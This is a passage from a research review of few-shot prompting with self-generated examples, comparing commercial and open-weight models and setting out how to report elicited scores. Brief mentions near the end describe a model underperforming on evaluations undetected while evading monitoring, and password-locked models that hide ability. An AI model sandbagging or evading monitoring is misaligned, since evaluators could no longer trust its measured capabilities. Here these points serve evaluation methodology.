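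To test whether the models learn methods from the solutions, the researchers kept every geometry question and answer but replaced the reasoning in each solution with the first solution's. With 16 examples, this made almost no difference. With 128, it lowered Qwen3-14B's score from 73.1% to 70.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 67.0% to 65.8%. The researchers take this as evidence that the models use the methods shown. But even with the copied reasoning, going from 16 examples to 128 raised the 14B model's score by 3.6 points, about half the normal gain, and the 8B model's by 8.1 points, nearly the full gain. Most of the smaller model's gain must have come from something else, such as the questions and answers themselves.

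Longer prompts also shortened the reasoning. On geometry, Qwen3-14B wrote 24% less before answering when the prompt held 128 solutions than when it held 16, though its accuracy rose. When the researchers switched its reasoning off, its accuracy with the same 128 solutions dropped from 73.1% to 65.8%.

### Similar problems and smooth sequences

On the reasoning tasks, the examples most similar to the test question did worse than the least similar ones or an unselected set. Auto-CoT had trouble with similar questions because GPT-3 answered them wrongly, but here the solutions came from the datasets. The researchers think the similar examples did worse because their methods didn't fit the test questions. In one case, the test problem is to find the height of a right-angled triangle. The closest match also involves a right-angled triangle, but its solution uses a rule about 60-degree angles that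 doesn't solve the test problem.

Order mattered as well. The researchers used an embedding model, which turns each solved example into a list of numbers $e_i$ that works like a position on a map. A sequence of examples is then a path, and the turn at each example is the angle

$$\theta_i = \arccos \frac{(e_i - e_{i-1}) \cdot (e_{i+1} - e_i)}{\lVert e_i - e_{i-1} \rVert \, \lVert e_{i+1} - e_i \rVert}$$

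The angle is 0 if the path goes straight and 180 degrees if it doubles back. Across random orders of the same 128 examples, accuracy tended to be higher when the turns were smaller, with a correlation of −0.55 between total turning and accuracy. The researchers then built a method that looks for a short path with gentle turns. The method needs no labels, so it would also work for self-written examples.

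A control order kept similar examples close together but made the turns sharp. With 16 examples, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% on geometry in the smooth order and 72.7% in the sharp one. With 128 examples, the scores were 75.1% and 74.5%. Qwen3-14B's gap on number theory also narrowed, from 6.1 points to 0.9. This narrowing is hard to reconcile with the study's other finding, that random reordering matters more as solutions are added.

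The smooth order raised GPT-5.2's geometry score by up to 5.4 points over the original order, but it often changed Qwen3-14B's number theory scores by less than a point. GPT-5.2 got its best geometry score, 81.2%, with 16 well-ordered solutions, and no prompt with 128 solutions matched it.

### Models from the second half of 2026

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a test of self-written demonstrations on models released since July. The closest experiments use correct answers from an outside source.

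*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in two settings, with one, two and four examples in each. With a low level of reasoning, the model's results nearly matched the study's reference run in five of the six cases. Without reasoning, they were far from it in all six, and in one setting the gap grew as examples were added. Letting the model reason therefore brought its results closer to the reference run than adding examples did.

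Examples can still help a lot when a task is unfamiliar and the model has to answer immediately. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed the names of fruits on a hidden grid, showed the model a random walk across it, and asked it to name the fruit two steps away in a given direction. Each demonstration was a complete puzzle with the fruits rearranged, so copying an old answer wouldn't work. Demonstrations raised accuracy in nine models from seven families. For three Qwen3 base models, tested with up to 32 demonstrations, the gains gradually levelled off. Models do poorly on this task without demonstrations, so their own answers would be a weak starting point for a label-free version.

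Base models still benefit from worked solutions. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on a new base model, longer solutions in the prompt generally improved several base models' scores on 500 MATH problems. For harder problems, the model's developers left out the examples because a model tends to match the length of the solutions it sees and may stop reasoning too soon.

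## Commercial and open-weight models compared

In the mathematics tests, whether examples helped seemed to depend more on a model's training than on its size. Companies that sell access to their models may train them differently from those that publish the weights, so commercial and open-weight models might also benefit differently from examples. A higher score doesn't by itself mean a larger gain from examples. In *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), a test of Islamic law, commercial models were right about 20 percentage points more often than open-weight ones, but adding examples helped little overall.

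The best evidence comes from direct comparisons, in which commercial and open-weight models get the same questions and the same sort of examples. Most of these comparisons use examples with gold labels, and few use self-generated ones.

### Integrated prompting on five models

Gwak and colleagues tested three commercial and two open-weight models, all without written reasoning. Subtracting each zero-shot score from the score with integrated prompting, where the model writes an example in the same reply as its answer, gives these gains in percentage points:

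| Model | Kind | GSM8K, zero-shot | GSM8K, gain | MATH, zero-shot | MATH, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Commercial | 48.8% | 9.1 | 33.3% | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | Commercial | 49.9% | 4.7 | 33.3% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Commercial | 36.0% | 5.2 | 34.4% | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight | 32.7% | 2.5 | 25.3% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight | 12.1% | 4.4 | 7.0% | 6.0 |

On GSM8K, the commercial models gained 6.3 points on average and the open-weight models gained 3.5. About half of that difference comes from GPT-4.1, the newest of the five. On MATH, the average gains were 4.9 and 4.5 points, and Llama 3.1 8B gained about as much as GPT-4.1. Each MATH score has a standard error of up to about 2 points, so these gains are too close to rank.

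The ranking also depends on how the gain is measured. Llama 3.1 8B's MATH score rose by 85% of its starting value, and GPT-4.1's rose by 19%. The gains were 6% for Llama and 9% for GPT-4.1 when measured as a share of the problems each model had missed zero-shot.

Pasting the example into a new prompt doesn't reveal a clear difference between commercial and open-weight models either. On GSM8K, it changed every model's score by less than a point. On MATH, OpenAI models had both the largest gain (4.2 points, GPT-4.1) and the only loss (0.7 points, GPT-4o).

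In Li and colleagues' older results with worked solutions, by contrast, the open-weight Llama 2 34B gained more on GSM8K than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did, although it also had much more room to improve.

### Gold-labelled examples on text tasks

In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with up to 160 examples. The models sorted software requirements into functional ones, which state what a program must do, and non-functional ones, which cover qualities such as speed and security. For each test sentence, the researchers picked examples with similar distinctive words. All the examples had gold labels, so wrong pseudo-labels can't explain the declines below.

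| Model | Kind | Effect of adding examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo | Commercial | Peak at about 5–20, then a gradual decline |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B | Open-weight | Peak at about 5–20, then a gradual decline |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open-weight | Levels off |
| Mistral 7B | Open-weight | Keeps improving |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Open-weight | Declines from the start |

When the models had to choose among 12 categories, however, the performance of the two Llama models and Gemma fell sharply as examples were added, while the GPT models held roughly steady. DeepSeek-V3 was still improving between 120 and 160 examples. Tang and colleagues conclude that large models cope better with long prompts. That fits these results better than a division between commercial and open-weight models, because DeepSeek-V3 is open-weight and has 671 billion parameters.

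Even the ranking of the models depended on the labels. In the 12-category task, DeepSeek-V3 scored 92% and GPT-4o 76% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels. After the researchers relabelled the data to match a newer edition of the industry standard, GPT-4o came first with 90.5%. They suggest that GPT-4o had trained mostly on recent text. But the relabelling also cut the categories from 12 to nine, which may have favoured some models.

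The split looks clearer in Dwivedi and Soni's test on 200 news articles. GPT-4o-mini did best with eight examples and Gemini Flash Lite with two, though neither gain was statistically significant. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout did best with none. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.53 to 0.87 with two examples, then fell to 0.55 with eight.

However, the experimenters cut off every reply after 20 tokens, so a model that starts by explaining itself may not reach the topic name. They describe Llama 3.3 70B as increasingly wordy when it had examples. Part of the difference between the models may therefore come from how briefly they answer.

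On tabular data, the open-weight Qwen3-8B and the commercial GPT-4o-mini responded almost identically to added examples. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) measured how often each model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first four examples added 0.035 for Qwen3-8B and 0.038 for GPT-4o-mini. Later gains were smaller: Qwen3-8B gained 0.021 between 16 and 64 examples, and GPT-4o-mini gained 0.018 between 8 and 64.

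### The gap in image tasks in 2024

The strongest claim of a gap comes from work on images. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024) gave models up to about 2,000 labelled images for tasks such as recognising skin diseases and classifying satellite photos. Across ten classification datasets, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o each gained about 17 points on average at their best number of examples. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.2-Vision 11B and InternLM-XComposer2.5, didn't benefit.

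The two commercial models also differed a lot. Jiang and colleagues estimated how many points each model gained for every tenfold increase in examples. On photos of the retina, Gemini gained 7.6 points and GPT-4o gained 0.3. On wildlife photos, Gemini gained 3.5 and GPT-4o gained 20.5. GPT-4o's accuracy often dropped with the first few examples and recovered only with many more.

Another test used self-generated labels, but only with Gemini. The prompt included 49 other images, first without labels and then with the labels Gemini had given them zero-shot.

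| Added to the prompt | Wildlife photos | Satellite photos |
|---|---|---|
| 49 images without labels | +6.5 points | +4.5 points |
| Gemini's own labels for them | a further 5.5 points | a further 2.7 points |

More than half of the gain on both datasets therefore came from the images alone. Without the same test on an open-weight model, this result doesn't show whether commercial and open-weight models differ in how much they gain from their own labels.

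### Newer image models

The 2024 gap doesn't hold across newer open-weight models. *QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on plots that engineers use to tune quantum computers. In the diagnosis task, the prompt contained one labelled plot for each possible outcome, and the model had to identify which outcome a new plot showed.

| Models | Kind | Change from zero-shot, in points |
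|---|---|---|
| Seven GPT, Gemini and Claude models | Commercial | +15.5 to +30.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open-weight | +23.9 |
| InternVL3 38B | Open-weight | +14.8 |
| InternVL3 78B | Open-weight | −1.4 |
| Five Qwen3.5 models | Open-weight | −9.3 to −18.4 |

Cao and colleagues call Gemma 4 the only open model that gained as much as the commercial ones, but InternVL3 38B's gain was within a point of GPT-5.4-Mini's. All five Qwen models improved on a separate task with only one worked example, so their trouble seems to be with comparing several labelled images.

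Even that isn't true of every task. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on images that often contradict what a model expects, such as a peacock with three legs. Qwen3.5 27B, which lost 9.3 points on the quantum plots, rose from 44.1% to 74.5% with 16 examples. Four other open-weight families gained between 9.7 and 18.3 points. Perhaps these examples helped because they only had to show the model that it should count the legs it sees, whereas on the quantum plots it had to learn what each outcome looks like.

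Few-shot examples can lower accuracy in commercial models too. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) reports that correctly labelled example images lowered accuracy in eight of 11 open-weight models on a four-way task, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar collapse. The commercial test used only 24 to 40 questions and one run.

Llama 3.2-Vision 11B, one of the two open-weight models in Jiang and colleagues' 2024 comparison, fell from 84% to 24% in Rostami's test. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another open-weight model, stayed at 96%. The result of the 2024 comparison may therefore have depended a good deal on which open-weight models the researchers picked.

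Some open-weight models may just need more examples to reach the same score. In *Retrieved Images as Visual Thought* (2026), models had to learn invented names for five classes of images. GPT-4.1 reached 100% with two examples per class. Qwen3-VL-30B, using a method that retrieves example images, reached 95.0% with two and 98.5% with four.

### Comparisons across studies

Comparing results from different studies can mislead because the tasks differ. Most of GPT-4o's curves for self-labelled classification peaked at 500 to 1,000 examples, on tasks with as many as 100 categories. Llama 3.1 8B needed about 16 gold-labelled examples to judge mathematics solutions, where it had only two categories to choose from.

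Other pairs of studies suggest no difference. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), two commercial Gemini 2.0 models levelled off at about ten examples on algebra problems and mostly got worse beyond 50. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested open-weight models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the best number of examples ranged from two to 15. Mistral did best with two examples on one dataset and ten on another, so a single model's best number can vary almost as much as the whole group's.

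### Other differences between the models

Model size is the obvious alternative explanation, but it often isn't public. Tang and colleagues leave GPT-4o's size blank, and for GPT-3.5-turbo they give the 175 billion parameters of the original GPT-3. Where sizes are public, larger models don't always gain more. Wang and colleagues found that larger Qwen3-VL models gained more on images that contradict expectations. But in *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), the Qwen models with 1.5, 3, 32 and 72 billion parameters benefited from three examples, while those with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion didn't.

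Release date also matters, because GPT-4.1 came out months after the Llama models in Gwak and colleagues' table. Cao and colleagues' test is more useful here, because Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 are both recent families and their results still moved in opposite directions.

The effect of training is harder to separate from whether a model is commercial or open-weight, because most commercial services offer only models trained to follow instructions, while open-weight developers often publish the base model too. In *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025) found that instruction training can make a model rely less on its examples when captioning images.

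Base models don't always gain from examples either. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) concludes that base models improve with examples, but in its own results with 20 attempts per problem, examples lowered the score in five of ten comparisons (five base models on two tasks). With examples, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 97.7% to 93.0% on GSM8K but rose from 52.1% to 72.4% on medical calculations.

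Rostami also attributes the differences in the image test to training rather than size, but infers this from finished models, which differ in other ways too. A proper test would require training the same model in two ways.

Commercial and open-weight models both vary in how long a prompt they can use. *CorpusQA* (2026) tested models on questions about large collections of documents. At 128,000 tokens, the best commercial and open-weight models scored similarly, with GPT-5 at 82.0% and Qwen3-235B-Thinking at 78.1%. At a million tokens, the commercial Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50.7% and the open-weight MiniMax-M1 scored 11.6%. A prompt with a few dozen short examples is far below either length, but one with thousands of examples or hundreds of images may not be.

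Providers can also put instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the user's text, and an outside experimenter can't see or remove them. If these instructions call for short answers, the model may already do what the first example would have taught it. If they call for explanations, examples may appear to help more.

A commercial model may also change without notice. Dwivedi and Soni used a Gemini model name ending in "latest", which the provider can point to a new model at any time. Jiang and colleagues used dated versions, which stay fixed until the provider withdraws them. Downloaded weights don't change, but some researchers use open-weight models through a hosting service, which can change its software or compress the model to save memory. Tang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 through a service, and Dwivedi and Soni ran the Llama models on another company's free service.

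### What access to the weights allows

Open weights let an experimenter start from a base model, the kind of model several label-free methods were designed for. In the ICM experiments, Llama base models outperformed commercial chat models, but the chat models were given no examples, so the result doesn't show which kind uses examples better. ICM can also be used on commercial models. Anthropic's own researchers ran it on a Claude base model, though people outside the company can't do the same.

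Weights also give exact probabilities for every possible next token. ICM needs the probability $p$ of each hidden label, which an open-weight model provides in one run. If a service returns only text, the experimenter has to ask the same question $m$ times and count how often the label appears. The standard error of that estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

If a label has a probability of 90%, estimating that probability from ten replies gives a standard error of 9.5 percentage points, and reducing the error to 1 point takes 900 replies. Scoring one set of 256 labels that precisely would take about 230,000 replies instead of 256 runs, and ICM scores a new set at every step. Rare labels may also be missed entirely. A label with a probability of 10% has a 35% chance of not appearing in any of ten replies. Its estimated probability is then zero, which makes the logarithm in ICM's score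 minus infinity.

Some commercial services return probabilities for the words a model writes, which Gu and colleagues used as one of their confidence measures for GPT-4o. With others, researchers can only sample repeatedly or ask the model how confident it is, as Jiang and colleagues do in their prompts. Open weights help less with reasoning models, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning before it. Estimating that probability requires sampling many chains of thought, even with access to the weights.

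How much access researchers have to a model can change the measured gain even when the model's ability is the same. On a puzzle about fruits on a hidden grid, Matsutani and colleagues scored open-weight models by which possible fruit had the highest probability. They had to score commercial models, including GPT-6.1-Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, by short text replies. Both kinds of model improved with up to 32 demonstrations, but the sizes of their gains aren't directly comparable.

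As with the mathematics scripts, examples can raise a text-based score just by making more replies valid. Suppose a model favours the right fruit on 40% of puzzles with or without examples, but a quarter of its replies name no fruit without examples and all of them name one with examples. If the invalid replies are spread evenly, adding examples raises the text-based score from 30% to 40% and leaves the probability-based score unchanged.

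Researchers also need a model's weights to study its internals or repair it. Gwak and colleagues could analyse attention only in an open-weight model. Rostami trained a small add-on for one open-weight model that raised the model's accuracy with 16 examples from 39% to 91% on a task with made-up labels. We don't know whether the same repair would work on Claude.

For models behind a service, Rostami suggests a simpler safeguard that needs no gold labels. The user measures how often the model's answer equals the label of the last example, and stops adding examples when this copy rate gets too high:

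$$K^* = \max\{K : \hat{r}(K) \le \tau\}$$

Here $K$ is the number of examples, $\hat{r}(K)$ is the copy rate, and $\tau$ is the highest copy rate the user accepts. With four equally common classes and a randomly chosen last example, even a perfect model's answer matches the last example's label about 25% of the time, so $\tau$ must be above 25%. The check catches copying but not other mistakes.

Commercial services also limit the experiments researchers can run. Jiang and colleagues left out Claude 3 Opus because it accepted at most 20 images per request. At 2024 prices, one wildlife question with 810 examples cost them $1.84 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Asking all 270 test questions separately would have cost about $500 for one point on the curve, but putting 50 questions in each request cut the price to about four cents per question.

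### Which differences come from access

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change its answers. If OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and someone ran it with the same settings and hidden instructions, it should gain as much from examples as it does now. Whether the weights are public therefore can't explain why GPT-4.1 gained more than Llama 3.3 70B on GSM8K, or why Qwen3.5 got worse on the quantum plots while Gemma 4 improved. Those differences must come from the models, the tasks or how the tests were run.

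Access determines whether an outsider can start from a base model, calculate ICM's score exactly, or repeat the experiment on the same model years later. It can also affect a model's measured score, since some models provide probabilities and others only text. An experimenter could measure this effect by testing one downloaded model twice with the same prompts, once using its probabilities and once using only its written replies.

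## What an elicited score shows and how to report it

Examples, scoring scripts and access can all change a score while the model stays the same, so a single score can't measure everything a model can do. People usually treat it as a lower bound instead, which is justified only if certain premises hold, and some of these often fail in practice. On this reading, a model that scores 78% with some prompt can do at least that well, and a better prompt might bring out more.

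### The lower-bound argument

Let $A(\pi)$ be the accuracy a model would have with prompt $\pi$ on an endless supply of questions of one kind, and let $\Pi$ be the set of prompts we are willing to count. The model's capability is then its accuracy with the best of them:

$$C = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} A(\pi)$$

The argument goes like this:

1. The experimenter's prompt, $\pi_0$, belongs to $\Pi$.
2. The best prompt in a set is at least as good as any other, so $C \ge A(\pi_0)$.
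3. The measured score is close to $A(\pi_0)$.
4. The model got its right answers by using the ability in question.
5. So the model has that ability to at least the degree the score indicates.

Step 2 is true by definition, even if the prompt is clumsy. Step 1 depends on what we want to know. With 1,000 gold-labelled messages in the prompt, we learn what the model can do after seeing 1,000 answers, which is little help if we wanted to know what it could do before. Self-generated examples avoid this problem as long as no gold labels got in, because everything they convey about the answers then came from the model.

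The argument gives no upper bound on what a model can do. Llama 3.1 8B judged mathematics solutions 17 points more accurately with 16 gold examples than zero-shot, so its zero-shot score was far from its limit. A model may also do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform in evaluations without being detected.

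### Right answers that don't show the ability

Step 4 fails when the right answers come from another source. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule revealed part of the answer key. Similarly, if the true statements in a dataset mostly came from one political side, a model that only recognised which side a statement came from would look like a good judge of truth.

Guessing also produces right answers. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and picks evenly among $m$ options on the rest. If it scores $s$, then

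$$k = \frac{s - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

If a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, a score of 78% corresponds to knowing 71% of the answers on four-option questions, but only 56% on true-or-false questions. This estimate is rough, since a model can often rule out some of the options, but it shows how much the test format matters.

Examples can also raise a multiple-choice score by putting more of a model's guesses in a readable format. On a four-option test, a model that guesses at random scores 12.5% if half of its replies are readable and 25% if all of them are.

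Training on the test set is a more serious problem, because a model that remembers the answers can score far above its real ability. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, recommends looking for specific evidence of this, such as long word-for-word quotations from known solutions or a high score despite poor reasoning. An unusually high score on one task isn't enough evidence by itself.

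Self-generated examples can also contain real test questions and their answers if the model saw the benchmark in training. Experimenters can check for this by comparing the generated questions with the test set. Private test questions are the surest protection, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun a programme that tests models on data it doesn't release.

### Sampling error

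Step 3 can fail through bad luck alone. A score of 78% on 200 questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{200}} \approx 2.9 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval runs from about 72% to 84%. A lower bound only has to account for the score being too high, so we use the one-sided limit, which is 1.645 standard errors below the score. This gives "at least 73%" instead of the "at least 78%" we would get from the score alone.

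This assumes that the 200 questions stand for a larger set of similar ones. NIST AI 800-3, a report from February 2026, calls accuracy on that larger set "generalized accuracy". It estimates this for 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard, using a statistical model that also estimates each question's difficulty. For the few people who care only about those exact 200 questions, there is no error from sampling questions, though a model's answers can still vary between runs.

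### Choosing the best of six prompts

The formula above is for a prompt the experimenter picked before seeing any scores. Papers on few-shot prompting often report the best score from several example counts tested on the same questions, and that score is partly luck.

Suppose six settings all have a true accuracy of 78%, and each is scored on 200 questions with an independent standard error of 2.9 points. The largest of six independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the best setting will score about 1.27 × 2.9 = 3.7 points too high on average, or about 82% instead of 78%.

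In practice the errors aren't independent, because all six settings answer the same 200 questions. If the sample happens to contain many easy questions, all six scores rise together, and this doesn't help any of them win. Only the luck that differs between settings can do that. It depends on $d$, the share of questions that one setting gets right and another gets wrong. With $n$ questions, the difference between two equally good settings has a variance of $d/n$, and each setting contributes half of it. The expected excess for the best of six is then about

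$$1.27 \sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

Independent settings with 78% accuracy would disagree in this way on 34% of the questions, which gives the 3.7 points again. Real prompts tend to disagree less. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B with eight examples and with none differed on 183 of 1,319 questions, or 14%. For 200 questions, the expected excess in percentage points is:

| Settings tried | Independent (34% disagreement) | 14% disagreement | 5% disagreement |
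|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The excess is even smaller if one setting really is better than the rest, because luck will then seldom decide which setting scores highest. The luck that all the settings share doesn't affect the choice, but it is still part of the 2.9-point standard error of every score.

GPT-4o-mini scored 78% on Banking77 with only its own labels, 16.5 points above its zero-shot score. This was the best result from several prompt sizes on 200 questions. Subtracting 2 to 4 points to correct for choosing the best result still leaves most of the gain. A 2-point gain from the same procedure would be very weak evidence of improvement, because choosing the best result could account for all of it.

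The bias grows much larger when the experimenter chooses a separate prompt for each question. In *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied an older GPT-3 model with seven or eight hand-written worked examples on most tasks. Accuracy was 0 to 7 points lower with one randomly chosen example than with all of them, which suggests that the extra examples added little. They then tried each example alone and, for each test question, used one that led to the correct answer if any did. Accuracy on GSM8K was about 83%, compared with about 60% for all eight examples together.

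This rule needs the answer to every test question, and in effect it gives the model eight attempts and counts the best. Flipping a coin on true-or-false questions would score about 99.6% that way. The gap therefore may not show that models are bad at telling which example will help, as the researchers suggest.

Selection probably also explains part of their most surprising finding. On easy questions, adding more helpful examples lowered accuracy, and on hard questions, adding more unhelpful ones raised it. But an example counted as helpful only if the model had answered the same question correctly with it. Accuracy therefore started at 100% on the easy questions and 0% on the hard ones, so any change to the prompt could only lower the first and raise the second.

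The standard remedy is to choose the setting on one set of questions and report its score on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends a three-way split in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Evaluators look closely at two to five questions to see how the model behaves, tune their prompts on 70–80% of the questions, and keep 20–30% for the final score. The Network calls tuning on the questions used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

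Those percentages suit a small benchmark poorly. With 200 questions, they leave 40 to 60 for the final score, and its standard error rises to between 5.3 and 6.5 points, which is larger than the bias of 2 or 3 points being removed. According to the guide, the percentages are a rule of thumb, and the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. An alternative is to split the questions in half, choose the setting on each half, score it on the other, and average the two results. Every question then counts towards the score, and no question is scored with a setting it helped to choose.

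Tuning has another drawback for label-free methods. If the experimenter uses gold labels to pick the number of examples, the labels influence the prompt even though none appear in it. Fixing the number beforehand, for instance at 16, avoids both this problem and the selection bias, but it may miss the best number.

### Example order and the plateau at eight

Going from four examples to eight along a few-shot curve changes which examples the model sees and their order, as well as their number. Schoch and Ji (2025) separated these effects in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* by repeating the experiment with many random orders.

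They drew 20 gold-labelled examples at random, shuffled them, and added them to the prompt one at a time, measuring accuracy after each addition. They did this for 20 different shuffles of each of five random draws, which gave 100 orderings for each pairing of a model with a dataset. The eight models had between 160 million and 13 billion parameters, and the eight datasets covered tasks such as sentiment analysis and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

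On average, as in earlier work, much of the improvement came in the first eight examples, after which accuracy rose only marginally. For individual orderings of the examples, accuracy kept jumping up and down as far as 20 examples instead of leveling off, and the best number of examples could be anywhere from one to 20.

Averaging many erratic curves should produce a smooth one. Suppose accuracy at each number of examples varies between orderings with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the orderings are independent, the average of 100 has a standard error of 0.5 points, so the jumps mostly cancel out. The plateau at eight describes the average result of picking examples at random, so someone with a particular list may do better with five or 14 of them.

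The effect of the first example was especially unpredictable. For nearly all the models and datasets, a single example could make accuracy much better or much worse than zero-shot, depending on which example was used. Min and colleagues had found that even one randomly labelled example beat none, but that result was also an average.

Schoch and Ji also tried to use their measurements to find good examples. For Llama 2 13B on one dataset, they took the six examples with the highest average accuracy and the six with the lowest. Results varied less across orderings with either set than with random examples. But when the prompt contained more than one example, random examples gave higher accuracy than either set.

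These are small models by current standards, and Schoch and Ji only infer that the results extend to larger ones. But order still matters for at least one recent commercial model, since GPT-5.2's geometry score changed by almost 8 points between two orders of 16 worked solutions.

Anyone reporting how many examples work best needs to test many orderings and more than one draw of examples, and to show the spread as well as the average. The number should be chosen from the average curve, because the peak of a single curve with 20 points is a best-of-20 result. The average over orderings is also a valid lower bound on what the model can do, without selecting the best ordering, because the best prompt can't be worse than the average one.

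To measure how much a score varies with self-generated examples, the experimenter has to repeat the whole procedure from the first unlabelled question. Reshuffling only the finished prompt misses some of the variation, because in bootstrapping the order of the examples in the first round can change the labels the model gives in the second.

### What evaluators ask for

Organisations that test for dangerous capabilities worry about scores that are too low, in part because research suggests that elicitation can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would, according to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's researchers start from a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data from leaking into tuning, and record both the techniques that worked and those that failed.

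Under METR's guidelines, evaluators improve the model's setup on one set of tasks and then test it on a separate set. A failure is spurious if it has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. METR's list of spurious failures includes refusals, software bugs and trouble following a simple format. Evaluators may fix these even during the final test, or count the attempt as a success. They leave real failures, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult concept, in the score.

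Under this scheme, an answer that a script can't read is a spurious failure, so the evaluator would fix the script. But the evaluator has to judge which failures are spurious. METR warns that its method can overestimate capability when evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious, and in that case the score is no longer a lower bound. METR also called the guidelines informed guesses, since it hadn't yet run a full evaluation with them.

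To move from a lower bound towards an upper one, METR has evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to improve it. METR also suggests testing the whole procedure on a password-locked model, which has been trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. A good procedure should reveal the model's full ability without the password.

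Label-free prompting would probably do poorly on this test. A model that hides its ability also gives bad answers when it labels its own examples, and those answers then go into the next prompt. Gold examples at least show the model correct answers, so it makes sense to try both kinds before concluding that the model lacks an ability.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets a higher standard for the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers who sign it commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises the risk of missing an ability, including one the model conceals. Their elicitation must match what relevant malicious users could do and the tools the model will have in normal use. The Code's examples include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, better tools and more computation. A few-shot score by itself would therefore not meet the standard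 whenever a realistic attacker could do more than write a prompt.

The Code's suggestions also include using large enough samples, measuring statistical significance, keeping test data out of training, and repeating runs with prompts of different strength. It describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Guidance on ordinary benchmarks is more recent. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announces a NIST draft released in January 2026 and open for comment until the end of March. The International Network built on that draft in July. Its guide has evaluators record every setting they tried, including discarded ones, along with the reasoning effort, provider and number of attempts per question. Without a list of discarded settings, a reader can't estimate the selection bias.

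The Network says that scoring should be the same for every model, but prompting may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. That is sensible for few-shot tests, since one model may need 16 examples where another does best with none. But the search for a good prompt should be equally thorough for each model. If one model gets the best of six prompts and another gets a single prompt, the first has an advantage of roughly 2 points on 200 questions.

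Developers' own reports for 2026 models don't always allow such comparisons. According to a summary by the digital agency Digital Applied (2026), the coding scores for Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's June system card are mostly averages of five trials at maximum reasoning effort, while competitors' scores come from those companies' own reports. In 20.9% of trials on one coding test, a safety refusal caused an older model to take over partway through, so the score doesn't measure Fable 5 alone.

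OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes to get a conservative upper bound, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a review of the card. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 40 and refuses 20. Its score is 40% if refusals count as failures and 60% if they count as successes, and its score if it never refused would be somewhere in between. The 60% is an upper bound only with respect to refusals, because a better prompt might also turn some of the 40 failures into successes. The review suggests that the few large jumps in Astra's results come from this adjustment, which is a good reason to publish both figures.

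### A model report entry

The entry below is for a label-free few-shot test. The model and all the numbers are fictional. The task is to judge whether a proposed solution to a mathematics problem is correct.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Model X, version of 1 October 2026, through its maker's service; immediate one-word answers, no written reasoning |
| Test | 400 claims, half of them true: 200 for tuning and 200 for the final score; guessing gives 50% |
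| Zero-shot score | 61% on the final questions |
| Full curve, tuning questions | 0 examples: 62%; 1: 63%; 4: 70%; 8: 75%; 16: 78%; 32: 78%; 64: 77% |
| Draws and orderings | Five runs of the whole labelling procedure, four orderings each, so 20 prompts per point; standard deviation of 3 points between prompts at 16 examples |
| Source of every label | Demonstrations: the model's own answers after two rounds of labelling. Gold labels: used to choose the number of examples, to grade answers and in one comparison prompt |
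| Rule for the number of examples | Set before the test: the smallest number within 1 point of the best average on the tuning questions, which was 16 |
| Final score | 76%, averaged over 20 prompts; standard error about 3 points |
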